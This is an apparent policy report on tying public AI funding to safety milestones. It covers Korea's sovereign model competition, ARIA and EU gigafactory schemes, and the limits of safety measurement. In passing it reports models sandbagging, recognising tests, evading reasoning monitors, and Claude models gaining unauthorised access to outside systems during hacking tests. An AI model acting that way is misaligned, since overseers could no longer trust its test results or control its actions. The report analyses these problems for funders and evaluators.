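On August 18 the ministry eliminated Motif after one round and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* is the source for the highest marks.

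| Part of the second evaluation | Points available | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|
| Global benchmark index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 |
| National tests | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 professional users | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

The global index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Motif's model scored 47 on it, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The published marks are close to what the teams would get if the ministry treated the index as a score out of 100 and converted it to a mark out of 25. On that scale, Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrinks to four points, and no team gets half of the 25 points available.

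Another formula could have given the leader all 25 points and the others a proportionate share. LG would then have received about 16.5 points, 8.5 fewer than Motif.

The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points on the experts' marks and five on the users' marks. A team that came last on both could therefore lose 7.4 points to a rival, which would more than cancel a four-point lead. The ministry said that Motif's technology was world-class but that the team had scored lower for usability. Without each team's total, outsiders cannot tell whether the other formula would have saved Motif.

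The ministry had some reason to limit the influence of one benchmark, since teams can train a model to do well on a test they know. Critics raised concerns about this practice, which Koreans call "benchmaxing", during the evaluation. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company said it found no evidence of systematic memorisation or over-fitting, so the ministry made no deduction. This is somewhat reassuring, but Artificial Analysis was checking its own test and had an interest in finding that it worked.

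### Disputed scores and changing rules

At first the ministry did not say which teams had led each part. It said that publishing the leaders in January had given them more prestige than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the others. Two days later, after criticism, it released the highest marks and the averages, but still did not publish any team's total or overall rank.

Motif then filed a formal objection. It asked for detailed scores and the experts' reasons, and asked whether the users had been told whose model they were testing. It said it was not asking to rejoin the competition. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them publicly. In October the same three teams were still competing.

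Keeping low marks secret protects a company's reputation, but it also makes it hard to tell a fair decision from a biased one. The ministry could have shown each team all of its own marks in private and published the conversion formula before the tests.

The two rounds are also hard to compare because the ministry had changed the tests and the teams by the second. The average benchmark score fell from about 30.4 out of 40 in January to 22.5 in August. The ministry had also raised the weight of independence and usability from 10 points to 15. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI trends change every three to six months.

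### How little safety counted

The national tests, worth 15 of the 100 points, covered safety, mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If these seven areas had equal weight, safety was worth about 2.1 points. A team that failed every safety question could then have made up the loss by scoring about nine points higher on the global index, a smaller margin than Motif's lead over Upstage.

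The four teams averaged 13.05 on the national tests and the best scored 13.4, so the worst must have scored at least 12.0. Their total scores across all seven areas therefore differed by at most 1.4 points. The teams may have been similarly safe, or the questions may have been too easy to distinguish them.

The ministry treated originality much more strictly than safety. Naver lost its place for breaking the originality rule, regardless of its total score, whereas the published criteria describe no minimum mark for safety. The experts also checked an "ethical" standard, which in the first round covered transparency and compliance with open-source licences. The ministry could set a similar minimum for safety, for example by refusing to fund any team whose model gave working instructions for a biological weapon.

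It would also need someone to test the models before release. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch*, South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, and had no legal channel for receiving unreleased ones. The ministry could probably create one for the funded teams by making early access a condition of their computing support.

### A much larger programme

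The government now plans a separate programme to build a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world. It has earmarked 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about 39 times the value of the computing in the competition's third stage. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. Companies would have to match the investment with private money.

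The ministry planned to invite applications once parliament approved the 2027 budget, which it expected in December. In October it had not decided how to select companies or structure the investment, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The terms reported by then covered chips, data and matching funds but included no safety condition. Officials were still discussing a specific performance target with experts.

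The state would buy shares instead of giving a grant. It might gain a say in when the company releases a model, but it would also lose money if it delayed a profitable one. An outside safety verifier would be even more useful than under an ordinary grant, because the ministry, like the company, would benefit financially if the model passed.

The new programme also complicates the old one. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry will choose the two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier programme in March. So companies may have to apply for the larger programme before they know whether they have won the smaller one. The ministry has promised to keep supporting the finalists through 2027, but some experts doubt that anyone will want their models if the frontier programme succeeds.

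### Britain's cancelled award

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees that they are safe in a particular use. In June 2025, ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for the programme's machine learning research, to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA's 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, excluded for-profit companies and barred universities from hosting the work directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. A company or university could set up a separate British non-profit to apply. This organisation needed "world-class cybersecurity" and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the organisation developed and released its technology for the benefit of humanity. Applicants could write up to 40 pages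 on how they would run the organisation, but only ten on the technical questions.

Applicants had to propose their own technical milestones, which they would refine with ARIA's staff at the start of the project. This lets the people who know the research best write the first draft, but it also gives them a reason to propose easy targets. To limit this, ARIA asked them to choose a numerical measure for each technical objective, test how well existing tools performed on it, and predict how that measure would change over two years, allowing for improvements in AI that would happen without the grant.

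Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million, or 20% of ARIA's contribution, from other funders. These promises could be conditional on winning the award, so the other funders owed nothing if the team lost. Like NASA's financial milestones, the requirement tested outside funders' confidence before most of the public money was at stake.

ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals when it stopped the selection, close to the application deadline. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025). Each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose no winner, ARIA's chief technology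 officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

A forecast of whether AI companies will do the research anyway can change a funding decision, even if the quality of the proposed team stays the same. Suppose the research would be worth £30 million if nobody else did it, and nothing if AI companies did. An £18 million grant would gain £6 million on average if there were a 20% chance of companies doing the work, but lose £9 million on average if the chance were 70%.

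Stopping was relatively easy because ARIA had not awarded the grant, so no project was half-finished and no winning team had hired staff. ARIA's leaders also let the director abandon his own plan quickly. But the teams that had prepared proposals lost their chance at the award through no fault of their own, and applicants may put less work into the next call if they expect the same to happen.

The cancellation also means nobody knows how the conditions would have worked. A board can have an excellent mission statement and still compromise on it when the organisation needs money. The call made governance commitments a condition of winning, but it did not fix how much of the £18 million would depend on keeping them later.

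ARIA has moved to shorter projects. Its current call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, funds teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate red team attacks each finished system. A proof covers only the properties and threats that a team specifies, so the red team can look for dangers the team left out. The short cycles also give ARIA about six chances a year to change a target that AI progress has made too easy.

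### The European Union's gigafactories

The EU is buying computing time instead of funding a particular model. In July 2026 it invited companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that buys supercomputers, is running the competition. The sizes and sums below come from its *Tender Specifications* (2026). Sizes are in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip.

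| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| EU money committed to each site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible further EU money for each site | €400 million | €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, which cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A medium site therefore needs at least €588 million of computing equipment to receive the full €100 million. The companies pay for the building and its running costs. Each site is likely to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so most of the money has to come from private sources.

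The companies have up to 18 months after signing the contract to get the site ready, and payments for computing time start only once it has passed a technical audit. The authorities then buy computing time for five years. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing, companies can claim payment every three months for the services they have delivered. If the EU and member states spread the minimum sum evenly, a medium site would receive €10 million a quarter.

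The authorities will therefore have no computing payments to recover if a company goes bankrupt during construction, but only companies that can raise a great deal of private money can take part.

### Money for the expansion

About €4 billion of the €5 billion that the EU may spend depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The companies must also meet their contract obligations and pass another audit after the expansion. Bidders must include a binding plan for the larger site, but the EU's contribution to it is only an estimate, and a company could do everything it promised and still receive no EU money for the expansion.

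The price of computing may change a lot before then, so the EU's tender includes a formula that adjusts 80% of the original price for inflation and for changes in the market price of AI computing. The other 20% stays fixed. Suppose the original price is €2 per hour for the equivalent of one H100. If general prices rise by 6% and the price of computing halves, the new price is about €1.25. This lets the authorities keep buying from the same company in 2030 without paying 2026 prices.

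Measuring capacity in H100 equivalents also lets companies use newer chips. The tender counts one Vera Rubin chip, in Nvidia's largest configuration, as 7.26 H100s. On that scale, the 10,000 chips in South Korea's frontier programme would equal about 73,000 H100s, just under the minimum for a medium gigafactory after expansion. Ministries have no similar common unit for comparing the safety of different AI models.

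### Security duties at the gigafactories

Many of the tender's safety conditions protect the site and its data from outsiders. The company leading each project must be under EU control, and the data from its core operations must stay in the EU. The project must comply with the EU's data protection law and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Sensitive work, such as research with military uses, needs stronger security.

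Each site must also screen everyone who wants to use it, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of its capacity. Any deal with a foreign customer that might threaten EU security needs approval from a public governance body, made up of officials from the European Commission and the participating countries. So do major changes to a site's ownership or purpose.

These rules focus more on who uses the computers than on how dangerous their models might be. A trusted European company could still train a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. The AI Act may apply to that model, but the company would have to obey it wherever the training took place. The public authorities could do more with the computing time they buy. For example, they could give a laboratory a large allocation only if it agrees to let outside experts test the finished model.

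Security also affects which companies win. Bids receive up to 15 of the 100 technical points for service quality, which includes cybersecurity, trustworthiness and help for users, and any bid with fewer than nine is rejected. A bidder could therefore partly offset weak security with good customer support. The technical points make up 40% of the overall quality score, so service quality contributes at most six points out of 100.

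The winners' contract sets out what happens if they break these rules, including when the authorities can end the agreement. The tender requires companies to meet its minimum conditions throughout the contract, but the opening audit mainly checks whether the site is ready to operate. That audit would be a natural point for a security milestone. Outside experts could try to break in, and the authorities could delay payments until the company had fixed any serious weaknesses they found.

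None of this has been tried yet. Bids for the large sites were due on December 3, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, because some countries needed more time to commit their share of the money.

### How much money depends on safety

The three schemes differ most in what a recipient could lose by neglecting safety.

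| Scheme | Before the award or next stage | After the money starts |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's competition | About 2 points out of 100 | The same small weight if the next evaluation uses similar tests |
| ARIA's cancelled award | The whole £18 million, if governance or security plans were inadequate | Would have depended on the negotiated agreement |
| EU gigafactories | The whole contract, if a bid scored too low on service and security | Depends on how the contract treats a breach |

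ARIA and the EU required adequate plans for entry, which is much stronger than awarding a few points for them. But a laboratory can still neglect its security after it wins funding. South Korea tests actual models at every stage, so it could catch such a decline, but it gives the result too little weight to matter much. A ministry could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum safety standard for entry and testing against it again before each tranche.

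In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some advanced models before release, outside the grant system. Money Today reports that five companies take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The general federal grant rules tie no specific sum to meeting a target, so an agency that wants a research grant to depend on AI safety has to write that condition into its own funding notice and award. The agency could, for example, hold back the last payment until the centre had tested the model, provided the centre agreed to test it and had enough staff to finish on time.

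## Why AI safety is hard to measure well enough to pay for

South Korea could have given safety much more weight, but the four teams scored almost the same on its national tests, so the results would have been a poor basis for large payments. A funder needs an indicator that improves only when the system gets safer, that the recipient cannot inflate, and that an outsider can check. No AI safety indicator yet meets all three requirements, and the ones that are easiest to check tend to measure safety least directly.

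### Scores that rise with general ability

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a safety benchmark cheaply, but a higher score may not reflect any work on safety.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The more capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks. When developers present such gains as progress on safety, Ren's team calls it "safetywashing". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, still count this among the main weaknesses of current tests.

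Suppose our ministry promises the hospital laboratory $1.5 million for raising a safety score from 70 to 80. The laboratory swaps the model inside its system for a newer one, the score rises to 82, and the ministry pays for an improvement it would have got anyway. If the newer model misses fewer urgent cases, patients benefit whatever the cause. But a more capable model may also give a criminal better instructions, and if the benchmark leaves this out, the score will rise while the danger grows. ARIA sensibly asked applicants to predict how each measure would change without the grant, though such predictions are hard to make.

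Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without memorising wrong answers. A ministry that paid for a score of 95% on such a test would be rewarding that memorisation.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

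*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. For example, 10,000 old hospital records in one tidy format look very different from a busy ward. If a model treats the two differently, its score measures only how it behaves in the test. Models can also hide dangerous abilities by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could.

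Developers and their reviewers now treat evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a practical problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its tests of the model, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness and found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

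Tests can still reveal large differences. Suppose a tester runs four AI models through 25 scenarios that give them a chance to cheat, and the models cheat in 1%, 4%, 50% and 60% of runs. Those results would help a funder choose between the first and last models.

Small differences in cheating rate mean much less. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between the two best models. The model with the lowest rate may be more honest than the others or better at spotting a trap, and an outsider cannot tell which from the cheating rate alone.

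Reading a model's written reasoning can help, because the reasoning sometimes includes references to the test. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Red teams and trials with people

A red team can adapt its attacks, so it finds faults that a fixed test misses. But it is hard to base payments on its results, because the number of faults it finds depends on how much effort it puts in. Suppose the hospital system has five serious faults and a red team has a 10% chance of finding each one in a week's work. The chance that it finds none is 59% after one week and about 0.5% after ten. A laboratory that must show "no serious findings" to be paid therefore has an incentive to prefer a one-week contract.

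Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-team exercises usually end once the model produces something harmful, without testing whether a person could have used the output or could have got as far with a search engine. Developers often publish only a short summary, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

They propose measuring *harmful capability uplift* instead. Researchers compare people using ordinary tools, people who also have the AI model, and the model working alone. The uplift is a ratio:

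*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If 4% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 20% complete it with the model, *U* is 5. A trial needs about 100 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the figures are 1% and 5%, *U* is still 5, but the trial needs about 470 people in each group. *U* also doesn't show the scale of the danger, since it is 5 for a rise from 15% to 75% too.

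This comes closer to the harm that people worry about than a benchmark does. But researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they substitute a similar, harmless task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an *R*² above 0.25, which could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Such trials can also take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. They therefore propose forecasting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks, which brings back some of the problems with benchmarks.

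### How many clean tests it takes

The worst AI failures should be rare, and a short test will usually miss a rare failure. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

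After *n* trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A limit of one failure per 100,000 requests is not especially strict, because a service that answers ten million requests a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day.

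Software can run 300,000 trials quickly, but someone has to decide which ones failed. If a doctor spends five minutes on each, that takes 25,000 hours, or about 15 years for one person. An automatic checker is much cheaper, but if it detects only half of the failures, the tester needs 600,000 trials with no detected failures for the same assurance.

The trials must also be independent. The laboratory could reach 300,000 trials by rewording 10,000 patient records in 30 ways each. If the system's mistakes depend on the patient's condition and not on the wording, these trials provide little more evidence than 10,000 would, and can only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

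All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that a network fault delays the blood results for one patient in 1,000, and the system misjudges one in ten of those patients. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate that the laboratory trials appeared to have ruled out. If the test records are always complete, another million trials will not reveal the problem. Deliberate attacks are worse, because an attacker looks for inputs that cause a failure and uses them repeatedly. Evaluation awareness also makes trials unrepresentative, since they all then take place under the conditions in which the model behaves best.

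### Counting incidents

Incident counts are based on real events, but someone has to find the incidents and decide what to divide them by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

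Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. While assembling material to share with METR, it then noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

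Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a reliable failure rate for Claude, because many of the transcripts in the wider scan came from work that gave it little or no chance to break into anything. A recipient paid for a low incident rate would prefer to use the lower figure.

The search for incidents matters as much as the arithmetic. If the ministry had paid for "no further incidents" after the first scan, it would have paid in error, even though no one had lied. The company that found the fourth incident did so partly because outsiders were about to look at its records.

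### Asking experts to judge the research

A ministry that distrusts numbers could ask specialists to judge a laboratory's safety research, but specialists often disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues note, for example, that biosecurity experts differ widely over how much risk AI adds.

Suppose the ministry tests possible reviewers on 100 pairs of research proposals that a large group of experts has already compared. An AI model agrees with the group's choice on 58 pairs, and a human expert agrees on 75. Someone guessing at random would match the group on at least 58 pairs about one time in fifteen.

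So the ministry cannot yet hand this job to an AI system, although that would be cheaper. A single human reviewer should not decide a $1.5 million payment either, since one expert in the field disagrees with the accepted answer in nearly a quarter of cases. A majority of a three-person panel would match the accepted answer about 87% of the time if the members made their mistakes independently. But their mistakes would probably be correlated, because people in a small field read the same papers and share the same enthusiasms.

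Agreeing with the group is also a weaker test than being correct, because the group may have misjudged some of the 100 pairs. For some proposals, it may take years to find out whether it did.

### Companies' reports on their own risks

A developer can also present a full argument, much like a safety case, that its models are acceptably safe. Such an argument can combine test results, security measures and how people use the models. But it can be wrong in more places, and its author usually wants a particular conclusion.

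Many of these arguments have rested on the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Painter (2025) warned in a talk for METR, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, that this was getting harder to show. METR had spent months designing research tasks that took skilled people eight hours, and AI models already did about as well as those people in their first two hours. By June 2026 the problem was worse. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on other evidence, including some supplied by Anthropic.

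METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why a correct conclusion may not be enough for a funder. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

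The August report covered a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was METR's response, published in October. The reviewers' best guess was again that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

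Their agreement therefore depended largely on the kind of argument that METR had struggled to support with tests in June, and it might not hold for the next model. A ministry would have released the payment if it had asked them "Is the risk low?" but withheld it if it had asked "Does the report establish that the risk is low?" The second question is better for a safety milestone because it makes payment depend on the laboratory's evidence rather than on whether the risk happens to be low.

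### How independent the reviewers are

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do this job at all, because it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

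Some of the terms have since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. But Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions make it hard for the public to judge the risk, just as it is hard for outsiders to judge Microsoft's quantum computer.

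Missing evidence can matter most when a measurement is near a threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a grant payment had depended on the speedup staying below two, a difference of 0.03 would have decided it, and no outsider could have checked the number.

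### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much simpler measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

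Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This works like a milestone grant in which the reward is permission to continue, and it would need no panel of experts to score the model. A limit on perplexity would also reflect gains from more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several and quotes two METR staff members who welcomed OpenAI's openness.

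The main objection is that developers measure loss after only the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look similar on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years of progress separate them. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would become less effective as developers found other ways to improve their models.

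Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, and publishes Anthropic's own curve. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the reply's examples, which compare loss with an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
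| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, but o1 and o3 are both more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the two stronger models. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored from 130 to 140 on the index.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It predicts the capability of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity might therefore at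 most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov adds that halving it could still be worthwhile, and that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' private models. The result may also overstate how well a limit would work, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan worries about this shift because relying more on reinforcement learning could be more dangerous.

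A developer under such a limit would also want a worse score, which is easy to get. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still do almost anything. Less obvious tricks might get past an inspector. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not the loss values.

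The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan offers to share data and proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these three measures, only the ability to evade monitoring is of much use for judging safety. Capability shows how much could go wrong, but two hospital systems built on models with the same perplexity could miss very different numbers of urgent patients.

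### What an outsider can check now

Security is the most developed of the things a verifier can check. Painter describes a scale from the research organisation RAND on which the third level should keep criminal hackers from stealing a model's weights, while higher levels aim to keep out foreign states. Outside specialists can inspect the controls and try to break in. Good security stops thieves from removing a model's safeguards, but it doesn't prevent harm from the model's ordinary use. It can also be expensive, which is a good reason for a public grant to pay for it. One person told Painter that a company of 30 might have to stop its research and put everyone on security.

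Access for evaluators is just as easy to verify, provided the agreement is specific. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model and could see its reasoning. It also received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. A ministry can count the days and read the editing terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so rivalry between developers need not prevent this kind of access. But a laboratory can give evaluators full access and still have an unsafe system, and the evaluators may miss the fault.

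A verifier can also confirm that a laboratory has completed a test and reported all of the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to register their methods in advance, in a secure archive if the details are sensitive, which makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing result. If the ministry pays for the completed test whatever the result, it is buying information about the system's safety, and the laboratory has less reason to choose an easy test.

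Some measures of oversight come a little closer to being good enough to pay for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI systems carry out, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A monitor that covers every action can still miss a harmful one, so the ministry would want to know how many deliberately planted failures the monitor catches. The verifier could plant 100 failures and count how many are caught, although real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

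Of the milestones a funder could pay for, repairs to known faults come closest to measuring safety. If outside testers find that a certain question makes the hospital system reveal another patient's records, they can ask it again after the repair, along with variations that the laboratory has not seen. If the system passes, the laboratory has probably removed one real danger, but the result doesn't show how many others the testers have yet to find. The contract should specify how much money depends on a pass.

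## How strongly to tie money to a weak measure

A funder can pay for safety without a perfect test, but the worse the test, the less money should depend on it. Economists have a simple model of this trade-off, which also explains when a reward does harm.

### One task and a noisy test

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a recipient whose funder pays a fixed sum plus a share of the measured value of its work. A larger share makes the recipient work harder, but also makes its income depend more on errors in the measurement. A recipient that dislikes risk will accept this only if the funder raises the fixed sum, so in the end the funder pays for the noise. With a single task, the best share in the simplest case is:

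share = 1 / (1 + *rc*σ²)

Here *r* is how much the recipient dislikes risk, *c* is how fast the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The best share is one half when *rc*σ² is 1 and one tenth when it is 9.

Suppose each extra dollar of public benefit from our hospital laboratory's safety work costs the laboratory less than a dollar until the benefit reaches $2 million, and more than a dollar after that. The test of that work is typically off by $1 million, and the laboratory would want an extra $1 million to accept income swings of that size. With these figures, *rc*σ² equals 1.

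If the ministry pays the full measured value, the laboratory does all $2 million of the work at a cost of $1 million, but the risk costs it another $1 million, which cancels the gain. If the ministry pays half, the laboratory does $1 million of work. Effort and risk then cost $250,000 each, which leaves a gain of $500,000. With a typical error of $3 million, *rc*σ² rises to 9 and the same half share produces a large loss.

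| Share of measured value paid | Combined gain if the typical error is $1 million | Combined gain if the typical error is $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | −$1.5 million |
| 100% | $0 | −$8 million |

Better measurement is therefore worth paying for. Averaging nine independent tests would cut the typical error from $3 million to $1 million and raise the best possible gain from $100,000 to $500,000, so the ministry could spend up to $400,000 on the eight extra tests without losing money. Averaging would not reduce an error that all nine tests share.

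A large AI company could absorb these swings easily, but gaming can still be a reason to limit its rewards. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Holmstrom shared, explains that a recipient with plenty of money and no dislike of risk should bear the whole gain or loss. On its own, that seems to favour very strong rewards for the biggest developers. Holmstrom and Milgrom note, however, that gaming, like noise, can make a weaker incentive best. If faking an improvement costs a company as much as making a real one, it should bear half the gain or loss, even if it doesn't mind risk. If faking costs a ninth as much, it should bear a tenth.

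Holmstrom showed in 1979 that pay should reflect the measured result and any other information that helps separate effort from luck. For example, a manager's bonus might depend on how the company's shares did compared with its rivals'. The ministry could do something similar when a laboratory builds its system on a newer model. If the safety score rises by 12 points, and the newer model would have added 9 points without any safety work, the ministry would pay for the remaining 3 points.

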